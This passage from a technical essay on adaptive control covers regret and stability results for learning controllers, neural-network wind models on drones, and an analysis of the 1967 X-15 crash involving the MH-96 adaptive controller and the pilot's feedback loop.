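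Vignola and colleagues build on this distinction with a condition called *controller identifiability*, which they credit to a 2026 paper by Zhaobo Liu and extend to costs that leave some or all commands unpenalised. Under this condition, any error that can't be detected while the optimal controller is running doesn't harm that controller's performance. If the condition holds, and the designer supplies a stabilising gain and rough bounds on the plant, expected regret grows no faster than the square of log T.

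The algorithm adds probing noise only during a warm-up whose length is proportional to log T, then applies certainty equivalence. If the state or the computed gain exceeds a limit, it returns permanently to the original stabilising gain. This protects the plant from a bad estimate but prevents further improvement.

They simulate a pole balanced on a cart, where the cost depends only on the state. From the pole's length, the designer knows the ratio in which a push changes the speeds of the cart and the pole, but not how strongly it changes them, and this is enough for the condition to hold. Over 700,000 steps, or nearly ten hours of simulated time, regret grew slowly with this knowledge, as the theorem predicts, and visibly faster without it.

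In general, nobody can check the condition before learning, because it depends on the true plant. The constant in the bound also worsens near plants that violate the condition. Vignola and colleagues prove a √T lower bound for a family of such plants, in which the optimal controller hardly acts, so its data contain little information about what its commands do. The constants in this lower bound are so small that it only rises above zero after about 44 million steps, so it is informative about eventual growth but not much use for runs of ordinary length.

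An operator also could not see the difference between the two rates in the cost record of a single run, because random noise alone makes the total cost vary by order √T, even under the optimal controller. The log-squared guarantee therefore concerns the average over many runs. It covers only linear plants, and Vignola and colleagues leave the extension to nonlinear plants for future work.

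## Neural-network models updated during operation

Many real plants are nonlinear. The wind forces on a drone, for example, depend on its speed, tilt and rotors in ways engineers cannot write down exactly, so researchers train neural networks to predict them. A network that keeps learning in flight trains on data that its own earlier errors helped produce.

In the October 2026 preprint *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, Li proves that a controller can refit a nonlinear model at every step and keep the plant stable on average, even if the fitted parameters never approach the true ones. The result covers common deep networks, but it is purely theoretical. Experimental drones have flown with learned, adapting wind models for several years, but their controllers are rather different from the one in the theorem.

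### Refit, then invert

Li's plant takes one command u and gives one output y at each step:

y(t+1) = f(θ*, recent outputs, current and recent commands) + w(t+1)

The function f is known, for instance the layout of a network. The vector θ* holds its d unknown parameters, and w is noise. At each step the controller does two things:

1. It picks the parameters θ̂ that minimise the sum of squared one-step prediction errors over all data since the start. The sum may exceed the true minimum by a fixed tolerance.
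2. It solves for the command at which the fitted model predicts that the next output will equal the reference r.

This is certainty equivalence again. Let Δ(t) be the fitted model's prediction minus what the true plant would do without noise. Since the fitted model predicts exactly r, the plant delivers

y(t+1) = r(t+1) − Δ(t) + w(t+1)

Li's benchmark is a controller that knows θ*, so its only error would come from the noise. Regret here is the sum of Δ² over the run.

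The equation also shows why the problem is hard. Fitting makes the model's errors small on past data, but control requires a small error at the present state, and the last bad command may have pushed the plant into a state that data doesn't cover.

### What the plant and the model must satisfy

The designer must name a bounded set that contains the true parameters. Within that set, the predictions of any two models may differ by at most a constant times 1 plus the size of the recent outputs and commands, so the disagreement can grow no faster than linearly with the signals. To explain this limit, Li cites an earlier result that if the disagreement may grow as any power above one, then for some model families with enough parameters, no controller can guarantee stability. A network of fixed size with bounded weights meets the condition if it uses ordinary activation functions such as ReLU,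 which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

The second step of the algorithm needs an invertible model. For every reference there must be a command u that achieves it, and the command may grow no faster than linearly with the signals. A model in which each extra unit of u always raises the predicted output by at least some fixed positive amount is enough. This condition includes the assumption from the one-parameter proof that the designer knows whether raising the command raises or lowers the output. Networks don't automatically meet it. If the fitted network predicts that u has no effect at the current state, the algorithm can't solve for a command that achieves the reference.

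The *minimum-phase condition* requires that the commands cannot stay large while the outputs and the noise stay small. It serves the same purpose as stable zeros in linear plants. Finally, the noise must average zero regardless of what happened before, with a constant variance σ² and not too many extreme values. A steady wind would give the noise a nonzero average, so the model has to represent the wind through its parameters.

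### Why the parameters may stay wrong

Under these assumptions, the average of Δ² goes to zero. The average of y² + u² therefore stays bounded, and the average squared tracking error goes to σ², the lowest value any controller can reach. The proof does not use persistent excitation.

The argument divides the allowed parameters into small cells, so that all models in a cell predict nearly the same. When the estimator picks a model from a cell for the last time, that model fits the earlier data about as well as the true model does, so its total error on those data is small. Models picked earlier from the same cell would have predicted nearly the same, so the total error they caused is also small. Only the last pick from each cell can cause large errors. The number of cells is finite, and the growth condition limits how much each bad pick can enlarge the signals.

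When two models fit the data equally well, using the wrong one does no harm as long as both make the same predictions in every state the plant reaches. If the plant reaches a state where they disagree, the wrong model's prediction error enters the data and counts against it. This is enough in Li's problem because only the output matters there. When the objective also penalizes the commands, a wrong model can predict perfectly and still lead to the wrong gain, as with the gain that stayed at 0.70.

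The maximum number of cells rises steeply with the number of parameters. With cells a tenth of the size of the set, Li's count gives up to 30 cells for one parameter and about 5 × 10¹⁷ for twelve. If disagreement between models is proportional to the distance between their parameters, and the noise is Gaussian, the average of Δ² falls as (log T / T)^(2/(d+2)). The table omits the logarithm.

| Parameters d | Bound falls as | Run length needed to halve it | Leftover error if the model is ten times more accurate |
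|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−2/3) | 2.8 times longer | 22 times smaller |
| 12 | T^(−1/7) | 128 times longer | 1.9 times smaller |
| 100 | T^(−1/51) | 2 × 10¹⁵ times longer | 1.1 times smaller |

For every d, Li constructs plants that the controller learns this slowly, so a better proof could not improve the rate for this controller in general. The constructions are elaborate, and real plants may be much faster to learn.

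The last column concerns unmodelled dynamics. Suppose even the best parameters leave an error of up to δ × (1 + the size of the signals). Then the plant stays stable on average if δ is below a threshold δ₀, and the average of Δ² has a leftover part of at most a constant times δ^(4/(d+2)). For a model with 100 parameters, reducing δ barely lowers this bound.

The threshold δ₀ also shrinks quickly as the number of parameters, d, grows. Li's formula limits it to at most a constant raised to the power −(d+2)/4. Even if that constant were only 2, δ₀ could be at most 0.09 with 12 parameters and 0.00000002 with 100. Li remarks that a wider or deeper network may fit the plant better, and so reduce δ, yet tolerate less error because the constants in the proof grow with the network. Li leaves the balance between these two effects to future research. An engineer therefore can't assume that enlarging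 the network makes the loop safer, although these are worst-case bounds and may exaggerate the danger.

### A perfect fit and a doubling output

The bounded parameter set looks like a technicality, but Li gives an example in which the controller fails without it. The model has one parameter:

y(t+1) = u(t) − 2 y(t) b(y(t) − θ)

The function b(z) is 1 at z = 0, falls to 0 at |z| = 1/4, and stays 0 beyond that. So the next output equals the command unless y is within 1/4 of θ, where a term of up to −2y is added. There is no noise, the target and the true θ are both 0, and y starts at 1. The right command is 0, which would bring the output to its target in one step.

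Suppose the estimator starts with θ̂ = 1, which no data contradict. The model predicts u − 2 for the next step, so the controller applies u = 2, and the output becomes 2. That measurement rules out θ = 1, but the estimator can now choose θ̂ = 2.

| Step | Output y | Estimate θ̂ | Error on all past data | Command u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no data yet | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
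| 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |

Each estimate places the extra push exactly where the plant is now and at least one unit away from everywhere it has been. The model therefore fits all the past data exactly but mispredicts the next step. After ten steps the output is 1,024. The true value θ = 0 also fits perfectly at every step, but least squares gives no reason to prefer it.

If the designer restricts θ to values between −10 and 10, the output still goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. At 16, no allowed θ is near enough for the extra push, so every allowed model agrees with the true plant. The controller applies 0, and the output goes to 0 and stays there. The restriction works because a bounded interval can hold only a limited number of separate places where the model is wrong. A loose bound also satisfies the theorem, but if the designer had allowed values up to a million, the same estimator would have driven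 the output past a million before it ran out of such places.

Instead of imposing a hard limit, the designer can add to the fitting criterion a penalty proportional to both the distance from the allowed set and the number of data points. If the penalty didn't grow with the number of data points, a long record would outweigh it. The hard limit and the penalty both resemble methods used in the update laws for drifting gains. Gaudio and colleagues relate projection to projected gradient descent in machine learning, and leakage to the common penalty on squared weights.

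### What a long-run average permits

Li's theorem bounds averages and also limits peaks, since the largest squared output so far must grow more slowly than the length of the run, T. The theorem would still allow peaks that grow forever in proportion to T^0.4. In one of Li's constructions, with a single ReLU unit and rare bursts of large noise, the controller's individual errors reach ever higher values while their average goes to zero.

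An average can hide a brief but large error. If a drone tracks perfectly for five and a half hours, except for two seconds when it is 3 metres off course, its root-mean-square error over the flight is only 3 centimetres. The theorem also gives no time by which the errors become small, because its constants differ from run to run.

### Twelve coefficients in the wind

The best-documented drone of this type keeps most of its network fixed in flight. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) approximate the wind force as φ(x)·a. The network φ computes four features from the drone's velocity, attitude and rotor commands, and the vector a holds twelve coefficients, four for each direction of force. They trained the network's weights beforehand (about 6,900, based on the layer sizes they give) and let only the twelve coefficients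 change in flight.

The training data came from 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six steady winds up to 6.1 m/s. Because a drone tilts into the wind, the network could have learned to infer the wind from the tilt, leaving nothing for the coefficients to represent. It would then have failed when the drone tilted for some other reason. O'Connell and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the wind from the first network's features, and penalised the first network when the prediction was accurate.

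In flight, the coefficients follow

dâ/dt = −λâ − P φᵀ R⁻¹ (φâ − F) + P φᵀ s

where F is the measured wind force and s combines the errors in position and velocity. The first term is leakage. The second corrects the force prediction, and the third responds to tracking error. The matrix P acts as an adaptation gain and is larger for coefficients that recent data have left uncertain, while R reflects how noisy the force measurements are. The controller subtracts the predicted force φâ from its command and adds ordinary feedback with fixed gains.

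With this law, the tracking error shrinks exponentially until it is within a fixed distance of zero. That distance grows with the part of the force that the features can't represent, the measurement noise, the speed at which the wind changes and, because of leakage, λ times the size of the coefficients. In a steady hover with one constant feature, the force estimate falls short by a fraction λ/(λ + g), where g is the combined gain of the law's other two terms. If λ is 1% of g, the shortfall is about 1%.

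In return, the guarantee does not require persistent excitation. Leakage caused bursts in the unstable one-parameter plant, but here the fixed feedback stays in place when leakage shrinks the coefficients.

O'Connell and colleagues flew a 2.6 kg drone in a wind tunnel for six laps of a figure of eight 2.5 metres wide. Each lap took 6.28 seconds. The table gives root-mean-square position errors in centimetres.

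| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | 8.5 ± 2.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gains with an integral term | 11.9 | 10.7 | 16.3 | 23.9 | 31.2 |
| L1 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 13.0 |
| INDI | 7.3 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 11.1 |
| Neural-Fly's update law, no learned features | 5.4 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Neural-Fly, features from another drone | 3.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 8.8 |
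| Neural-Fly | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 7.6 |

Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI) computes the disturbing force from measured acceleration. Like L1 control and the version without learned features, it can correct a force only after detecting it. The learned features depend on the drone's own motion, so the predicted force changes as soon as the drone turns. The controller with learned features shares its update law with the one in the fourth row, so comparing them isolates this effect. The features reduce the error in every column.

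The advantage over INDI shrinks outside the training range, from 38% at 4.2 m/s to 32% at 8.5 m/s and 12% at 12.1 m/s, which is twice the strongest wind in the training data. It is 32% in the varying wind, but the lap and the wind's cycle both lasted 6.28 seconds, so the gusts came at the same places on every lap. Six laps take only 38 seconds, which is too short to show slow drift of the kind that took minutes to destabilise Rohrs's plant, so the case against drift here depends on the proof.

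During the system's development, P sometimes stopped being positive definite when the onboard computer updated it with the simplest numerical method, even though the continuous-time equations were sound. Some corrections could then point the wrong way. O'Connell and colleagues replaced the method with a two-step update that avoids this problem.

### Adapting more of the network

O'Connell and colleagues changed only the coefficients because updating a whole network was too slow for a control loop on a small robot and could produce unpredictable outputs that destabilise the loop. The predicted force is also linear in the coefficients, so the usual Lyapunov argument applies, whereas the force is nonlinear in the weights of deeper layers. But fixed features can't represent a force unlike any they were trained on, however well the coefficients adapt.

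Two years later, one of the same researchers helped show that a controller can adapt the whole network. In *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees*, He, Choudhary and Shi (2024) first train a network to predict coming disturbances from recent flight data, without labels for the wind. During flight, an update law with a stability proof then changes all the network's weights. In real flights under strong, changing wind, they report results 19 to 39% better than several classical and learning-based adaptive controllers. This weakens the objection that adapting the whole network must be unsafe, though the proof covers only their update law and would not apply to a drone that ran ordinary gradient descent on all its weights.

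Altawaitan and Atanasov (2026), in *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*, trained a network of about 10,000 weights in simulation to predict a drone's whole motion. In flight, they adjust every layer, but only along its five strongest directions, which leaves 25 adjustable numbers per layer and 100 in total. A penalty pulls these numbers back towards zero, the value at which the network is unchanged from training, and the algorithm accepts an update only if it improves the fit to recent data.

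They then hung a 350-gram load from the drone, 35% of its weight. With adaptation, the drone reached the correct height within about 7 seconds, but without adaptation it stayed too low. Adaptation reduced the position error from 13.6 to 10.7 cm on a figure of eight and from 13.4 to 9.9 cm on a circle. They report no failures and do not prove a stability theorem.

The experiment does not show that adapting the deeper layers was necessary. It compared adaptation only with no adaptation, and an extra weight adds a nearly constant downward force, which an ordinary integral term would also compensate for. An INDI inner loop was also running.

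Other designs retrain in batches. In *Learning on the Fly* (2025), a drone uses the average of three networks' predictions of the acceleration that its basic model misses. The system retrains the networks every 3 seconds, using the last 2 seconds of data when hovering or the last 5 when following a path. Every 5 seconds, it also retrains the controller in a simulator that includes the networks' predictions. It therefore cannot fully adapt to wind that changes within a few seconds. Two seconds of steady hovering also provide little information about other kinds of flight, and the heated tank's estimates drifted when its data were similarly limited.

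*Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026) describes a controller that learns corrections during flight and uses each one only after it passes a validation test. When a 5 m/s wind began during a hover test, it pushed the drone noticeably off position and left a persistent offset. The controller then trained, validated and installed a correction while keeping the drone under control. Where the original model was already adequate, adaptation changed the result by only 1.9%.

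Faster learning can also change the task being learned. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026), a separate module speeds up the manoeuvre once the tracking error is small enough. Better predictions from the model therefore lead to faster flight, which produces forces not yet in its training data. The real flights tested the system as a whole, but the 5 m/s wind test was simulated.

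### Would the theorem cover the drone?

If Li's controller replaced Neural-Fly's on the same drone, the growth condition would hold, because the network uses ReLU units and a designer can bound its weights. Most of the other conditions would be hard to meet.

The theorem requires constant parameters, but the wind changes. Li's estimator weights all data equally, so after ten calm minutes and one minute of steady wind, a least-squares estimate of the wind force would be 1/11 of the true value. Neural-Fly discounts old data and adapts within seconds.

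The algorithm also requires each command to affect the next measurement. Neural-Fly's control step lasts 20 milliseconds, and O'Connell and colleagues measured computation and communication delays of 15 to 30 milliseconds. When the delay exceeds one step, the current command does not affect the next measurement, so the algorithm cannot invert the model as it needs to. Neural-Fly's theorem also omits this delay, along with the time the drone needs to tilt.

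The minimum-phase condition depends on which output y the engineer chooses. Suppose the drone is modeled as a point mass whose force stays constant within each step. If y is position, hitting the target exactly at every sample requires reversing the leftover velocity each time, so the commands alternate in sign without dying out, and noise makes them grow. If y is velocity, this doesn't happen. With either output, the inversion step may require more force than the rotors can deliver, because this drone's maximum thrust is 2.2 times its weight.

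The theorem assumes that the controller finds a nearly perfect fit at each step. Li notes that a finite search can find one, but even ten trial values for each of twelve parameters make 10¹² combinations. The drones instead adjust the previous estimate a few times to reduce the error, which the theorem does not cover. Li lists efficient computation, changing parameters and limited commands as topics for further work.

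The two controllers differ most in how they use the learned model. In Li's controller, the model determines the entire command, so a bad fit produces a bad command, as in the doubling example. In Neural-Fly, the model supplies a correction to feedback that would keep the drone in the air without it. O'Connell and colleagues show that the tracking error stays bounded for any learning method, as long as the error in the predicted force is bounded too. A designer who distrusts the learning could therefore cap the predicted force. This would limit the worst effect of a bad estimate, but the drone would track less well in winds whose force exceeds the cap.

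## The X-15 accident of 1967, with a pilot and an adaptive controller in one loop

Unlike the drones in these experiments, which followed planned paths, the X-15 had a pilot, whose corrections affected both the aircraft and the settings of its adaptive controller. A B-52 bomber carried this American rocket aircraft under its wing to 45,000 feet, where the X-15 was released. It then flew freely for about twelve minutes and glided to a landing. It could exceed Mach 6, and one flight reached 354,200 feet (108 km). On 15 November 1967, the third of the three X-15s broke up during its descent, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only accident that killed a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

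### Oscillation as a gauge

The third X-15 was the only one to carry the MH-96, an adaptive controller from Honeywell. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it worked. The pilot's stick set a desired rate of rotation. A reference model smoothed this command, with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller subtracted the measured rate from the smoothed command, multiplied the difference by a gain k, and used the result to move the tail surfaces.

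Let L be the control effectiveness, meaning the angular acceleration that one degree of tail movement produces. L is nearly zero above the atmosphere and large in fast flight through dense air. The strength of the feedback loop is proportional to kL, where k is the controller's gain. Because the actuators lag, the loop begins to oscillate when kL reaches a critical value c, so the highest usable gain is c/L.

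The MH-96 found this gain without measuring airspeed or altitude. It raised k until a small oscillation appeared, then adjusted k to limit the oscillation's amplitude. A filter passed only signals near the frequency at which the loop first becomes unstable, and a rectifier turned the filtered signal into an amplitude. A motor lowered k when the amplitude was above a set level and raised it otherwise.

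Unlike the update law that Rohrs tested, the MH-96 sensed the stability limit of the real loop, including the effect of any unmodelled dynamics. But it relied on the assumption that a signal at the critical frequency meant the gain was too high and that no signal meant it was too low, and NASA reports several exceptions to this.

| Event | Signal after the filter | Effect on k |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise or brisk stick movements | present, although the gain is not too high | too low |
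| Play in the mechanical linkage | absent until a disturbance takes up the play | too high |
| A large, slow command that saturates the electronics | absent, because saturation masks the oscillation | too high |

The gain was usually away from its critical value, but pilots seldom noticed. If feedback is ten times as strong as the aircraft's own resistance to turning, the aircraft reaches 91% (10/11) of the commanded rate. Halving the gain lowers this only to 83% (5/6).

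### The record before the accident

The MH-96 first flew on 20 December 1961 and made 65 flights, including the accident flight. Pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s in reasonably dense air. They preferred it above the atmosphere and during re-entry, when its higher gain damped most of the swinging before the deceleration built up. One pilot wrote that it left him time for checking instruments and "sightseeing". In a simulator, the MH-96 let pilots fly versions of the X-15 that were otherwise uncontrollable.

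The equipment had only two lasting failures that affected its performance, and the pilot noticed one of them. Maintenance technicians found eight more faults that had not affected performance in flight. The controller had two channels per axis, and when one failed, the gain in the other rose to compensate, which kept the aircraft flying well but also hid the fault from the pilot.

On two earlier flights, however, the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll. NASA prints the record of one of these flights, in which the pilot made a modest pitch command together with some roll. The pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value, and the actuators reached their maximum speed. Pitch and roll used the same tail surfaces, so the pitch oscillation left no movement for controlling roll. The pilots regained control on both flights, but the same mechanism later contributed to the loss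 of the aircraft.

Above the atmosphere, small rocket thrusters turned the X-15. The MH-96 armed them when its gain was high, which normally meant that the air was too thin for the tail surfaces to have much effect. During development, engineers found that a sharp stick movement could lower the gain enough to switch the thrusters off. They filtered the signal and changed the switching logic to tolerate short dips in gain.

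### Flight 3-65

Adams separated from the B-52 at 10:30:07 and climbed steeply towards a planned 250,000 feet. At 10:31:07, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip pod began to arc, causing electrical noise that lasted until 10:33:53. These times are from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the noise held the controller's gains down. This would have mattered little in dense air, where the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the MH-96 armed the thrusters when the average gain rose above 90% of its maximum and disarmed them when it fell below 60%. The thrusters stayed off for nearly all the time the aircraft was above the atmosphere, and the pilot had no warning light to show this. By coincidence, they had usually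 just come back on when he was due to begin a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded.

At 10:31:28, Adams reported warning lights for the computer and instruments. Six seconds later he switched his attitude indicator to a precision mode for the experiments. Between 10:31:40 and 10:32:00 he rocked the wings for one experiment and exceeded the specified bank angles, and the nose began drifting slowly to the right. The noise also disconnected the pitch and roll servos. Adams reported this at 10:32:28 and re-engaged them within about five seconds.

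The aircraft peaked at 266,000 feet, according to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. The drift paused there with the nose 15 degrees to the right. At 10:33:05, Adams switched to a left-hand stick that directly operated a separate set of thrusters. Thompson and Welsh think he had realised that something was wrong, but he then turned the nose even further from the flight path.

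The pilot probably misread the attitude indicator, which served two modes. Barshi and colleagues find that his stick movements fit the normal mode, although the display was in precision mode. If so, he mistook one quantity for another, and his corrections could not reduce the heading error. The MH-96 would have resisted the turn if its thrusters had been armed. At 10:33:25, the ground controller told him that he was a little high but in "real good shape". According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the control room had no heading indicator, and the accident board later recommended installing one.

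The aircraft was flying sideways as it fell through 240,000 feet. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5. Adams said at 10:33:39 that the controls felt "squirrelly" and at 10:34:01 that he was in a spin. He held his controls against the spin for most of its duration. About ten seconds in, a circuit meant to detect a broken gyroscope mistook the high yaw rate for a fault and switched off the yaw damping, again without warning the pilot. At 10:34:30, after three turns and at about 118,000 feet, the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive at Mach 4.7.

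By then all the gains had risen to their maximum, because the large commands and rotation rates masked the signal that should have lowered the gains. Air is about sixteen times as dense at 60,000 feet as at 118,000 feet, so at equal speed the critical gain is about a sixteenth as large at the lower altitude. At 10:34:37, the pitch loop became unstable. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second, so each full cycle took 1.5 seconds.

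An actuator at its speed limit also adds lag. Suppose the controller commands a swing of 20 degrees to either side, but the control surface can move only 10 at this frequency. The surface keeps moving until it meets the command, a sixth of a cycle after the command peaks. Larger commands increase this lag towards a quarter of a cycle, which makes feedback less able to damp the motion.

The oscillation should have reduced the adaptive controller's gain, but did not because it had saturated the system. It also used up the tail movement that Adams needed to control roll. At 10:34:54, after about eleven cycles, the aircraft broke up at 60,000 to 65,000 feet, under loads of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways.

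### Four explanations

The table shows how four accounts divide responsibility for the accident, starting with the January 1968 report of the joint Air Force and NASA board.

| Account | How the pilot lost control | Part played by adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Accident board | distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo, with control already degraded by the electrical fault | the controller's oscillation broke up the aircraft |
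| Thompson and Welsh | noise lowered the gains and disarmed the thrusters, and the pilot misread the display | a contributing cause both before the spin and after it |
| Dydek and colleagues | the electrical fault cost one tail surface 80% of its effect | the adaptive gain could not cope with the changed aircraft |
| Barshi and colleagues | an untested experiment, missing warnings and a confusing display | the controller's oscillation destroyed the aircraft |

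Dydek and colleagues disagree with the others about what the electrical fault did. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, and reduced the effect of the right tail surface by 80% after 80 seconds. The heading then drifted to about 15 degrees, and the aircraft entered a spinning dive while the adaptive gain oscillated. This resembles the accident, but they chose the tail fault because the electrical fault could have caused it. Thompson and Welsh's flight record shows a different sequence, involving low gains and disarmed thrusters. The simulation could not have reproduced that sequence, because it controls the aircraft only through the engine, the tail surfaces and the rudder.

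It also replaced Adams with a fixed *PID* controller (a PI controller that also responds to the error's rate of change), which could not misread a display. Unlike the real aircraft, the simulated one never recovered from the spin. Its wing-rocking was not excessive.

Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design. Its core is a conventional controller with integral action, tuned at ten points along the planned flight. An adaptive part with bounded parameters adds corrections. It calculates how much of the error comes from the actuators reaching their limits and does not adapt to that share. With this controller and the same fault, the aircraft completed the flight, although its control surfaces spent long periods at or near their limits.

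They conclude from this that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, but one simulated fault cannot support that claim. They also don't report how the conventional part would have performed alone, so we cannot tell how much adaptation contributed. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more cautious, describing how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

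Barshi and colleagues, who also took part in the 2014 NASA review, disagree with the board about Adams. They found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They argue that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had called it off when the malfunctions appeared. They also think Adams would probably have prevented the final oscillation if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he took the left-hand stick, as the procedure required.

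A smaller disagreement concerns the cause of the break-up. Barshi and colleagues attribute the fatal loads to the oscillating control surfaces. NASA's 1971 report instead says that the loss of damping let the motions left over from the spin continue until they overloaded the structure. Thompson and Welsh describe both effects. If the loss of damping mattered most, separate surfaces for pitch and roll might have saved the aircraft even with the gain too high.

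Thompson and Welsh concede that faster actuators, separate surfaces or an all-electric stick would have prevented this failure. But they write that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. That seems right, because both gain errors came from the same rule for inferring the right gain from one filtered signal. The gain was too low above the atmosphere, which disabled the thrusters, and too high on the way down, which caused the oscillation. The untested experiment, the display and the silence from the ground made those errors much harder to survive.

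### The pilot as part of the plant

A pilot who steers by watching an error closes a feedback loop of his own, around the aircraft and its controller together. In the 1960s, the American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues described such loops with the *crossover model*. Their experiments showed that trained people change the way they respond until person and plant together behave roughly like an integrator with a delay:

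de/dt = −ω e(t − τ)

Here e is the error, τ is the person's effective delay, and ω is the *crossover frequency*, which measures how fast the person corrects errors. The description holds for frequencies near ω. If the stick sets the aircraft's rate of rotation, the pilot only has to move it in proportion to the attitude error. If the stick sets angular acceleration instead, the pilot must also respond to how fast the error is changing, or the aircraft will overshoot.

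The loop is stable only if ωτ is less than π/2. With a delay τ of 0.3 seconds, ω must stay below 5.2 radians per second. A pilot working at 3 radians per second has a safety factor of 1.75, so if a controller raises the aircraft's response to the stick by more than 75% before the pilot has reduced his own gain, the error oscillates with growing amplitude. The crossover model describes the loop after the pilot has adjusted, so it does not guarantee stability while he is still adjusting.

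A change in the type of response is worse. Suppose the stick suddenly sets acceleration instead of rate, while the pilot still pushes in proportion to the error. The loop becomes

d²e/dt² = −K e(t − τ)

where K combines the pilot's gain and the strength of the thrusters. For any positive delay this loop is unstable at every K. With K = 1 and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the oscillation grows about two and a half times per cycle of 6.5 seconds. Reducing K slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

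Adams faced a change of this type when he moved from the MH-96's rate commands to the left-hand stick, which controlled thrust directly. X-15 pilots had practised direct thruster control, and the record does not show that he handled the change badly. But he was misreading the display at the time, and the MH-96 was still engaged, so it could also act on the aircraft whenever its thrusters rearmed. Neil Armstrong had met a similar conflict in 1962, on the fourth flight with the MH-96. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) describes how he tried to push the nose down while an automatic angle-of-attack hold opposed him.

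### A limit that better adaptation cannot remove

An ideal adaptive controller would make the aircraft behave like its reference model at all times, so the pilot would not have to deal with these changes. Even then, the loop that includes the pilot can be unstable. Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues studied this problem with linear models of a person with a reaction delay in *Stability limit of human-in-the-loop model reference adaptive control architectures* (2018).

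In the ideal case, the usual stability proof shows that the difference between the aircraft and its reference model stays bounded, whatever the pilot commands. The pilot is therefore flying the reference model plus a bounded disturbance. Everything stays bounded if the pilot and the reference model form a stable loop. Otherwise, the pilot's commands can grow without limit, and the adaptive controller will make the aircraft follow them.

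We can calculate the limit for the MH-96's pitch model. Let the pilot command a rate of h degrees per second for each degree of attitude error, after a delay of τ seconds. The model adds a lag of half a second, and integrating the rate gives the attitude. The loop reaches the edge of instability at the frequency ω where

arctan(ω/2) + ωτ = π/2

and the corresponding pilot gain is h = ω√(1 + ω²/4).

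| Pilot's delay τ | Frequency at the limit | Largest stable gain h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 3.0 rad/s | 5.3 |
| 0.3 s | 2.4 rad/s | 3.6 |
| 0.5 s | 1.7 rad/s | 2.3 |

The adaptation gain does not appear in these formulas, so faster learning cannot raise the limit, but a faster reference model can. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the limit rises from 3.6 towards 5.2 as the model's lag shrinks to zero. However, following a faster model requires faster tail movements, and the X-15's actuators were already reaching their limits. The calculation treats the pilot's gain and delay as constant. An alarmed pilot may push harder and an overloaded one may respond later, and both changes reduce the margin.

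On the real X-15, the pilot's inputs also changed the controller's settings, which the ideal calculation leaves out. The pilot reasonably held the controls against the spin, but this helped keep the gains at their maximum during the dive that followed.

The pilot had little chance of feeling this. Thompson and Welsh report that the aircraft felt solid until the pilot lost control, because neither the stick forces nor the response changed as the airspeed fell. They attribute this to the rate-command design rather than to adaptation itself. They doubt that the X-15 needed an adaptive controller, since the fixed-gain versions had handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6. They suggest switching between a few fixed gains if one was not enough. This would have sacrificed some of the damping that pilots valued during re-entry, but engineers could have tested each gain before flight.

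## Games between people and adapting machines

The X-15's pilot and its adaptive controller served the same goal, but together they lost control of the aircraft. When a person and an adaptive machine have different goals, their loop can settle into a stable state that doesn't suit one side's goal. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports three online experiments on such loops, with 20 people in each. A peer-reviewed version appeared under the same title in *Scientific Reports* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), but the figures below come from the 2023 preprint.

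### Two costs and one visible bar

Participants saw a black bar on a screen and moved a mouse or a finger sideways to keep the bar as small as possible. Their position gave an action h, from −1 at the left edge to +1 at the right. The bar's height was the square root of a cost that also depended on a second number, m, which a program controlled and the participants never saw:

c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

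The program, called the machine from here on, had a cost of its own:

c_M = ½m² + h² − hm

The person's cost is zero at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's is zero at h = m = 0. Neither side sets both numbers, so neither can reach its optimum on its own. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on several parties, predicts different outcomes based on what each side takes into account.

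A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of actions at which neither side can lower its cost by changing only its own action. For a fixed m, the person's cost is lowest where h − m/3 + 2/15 = 0. For a fixed h, the machine's cost is lowest at m = h. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2.

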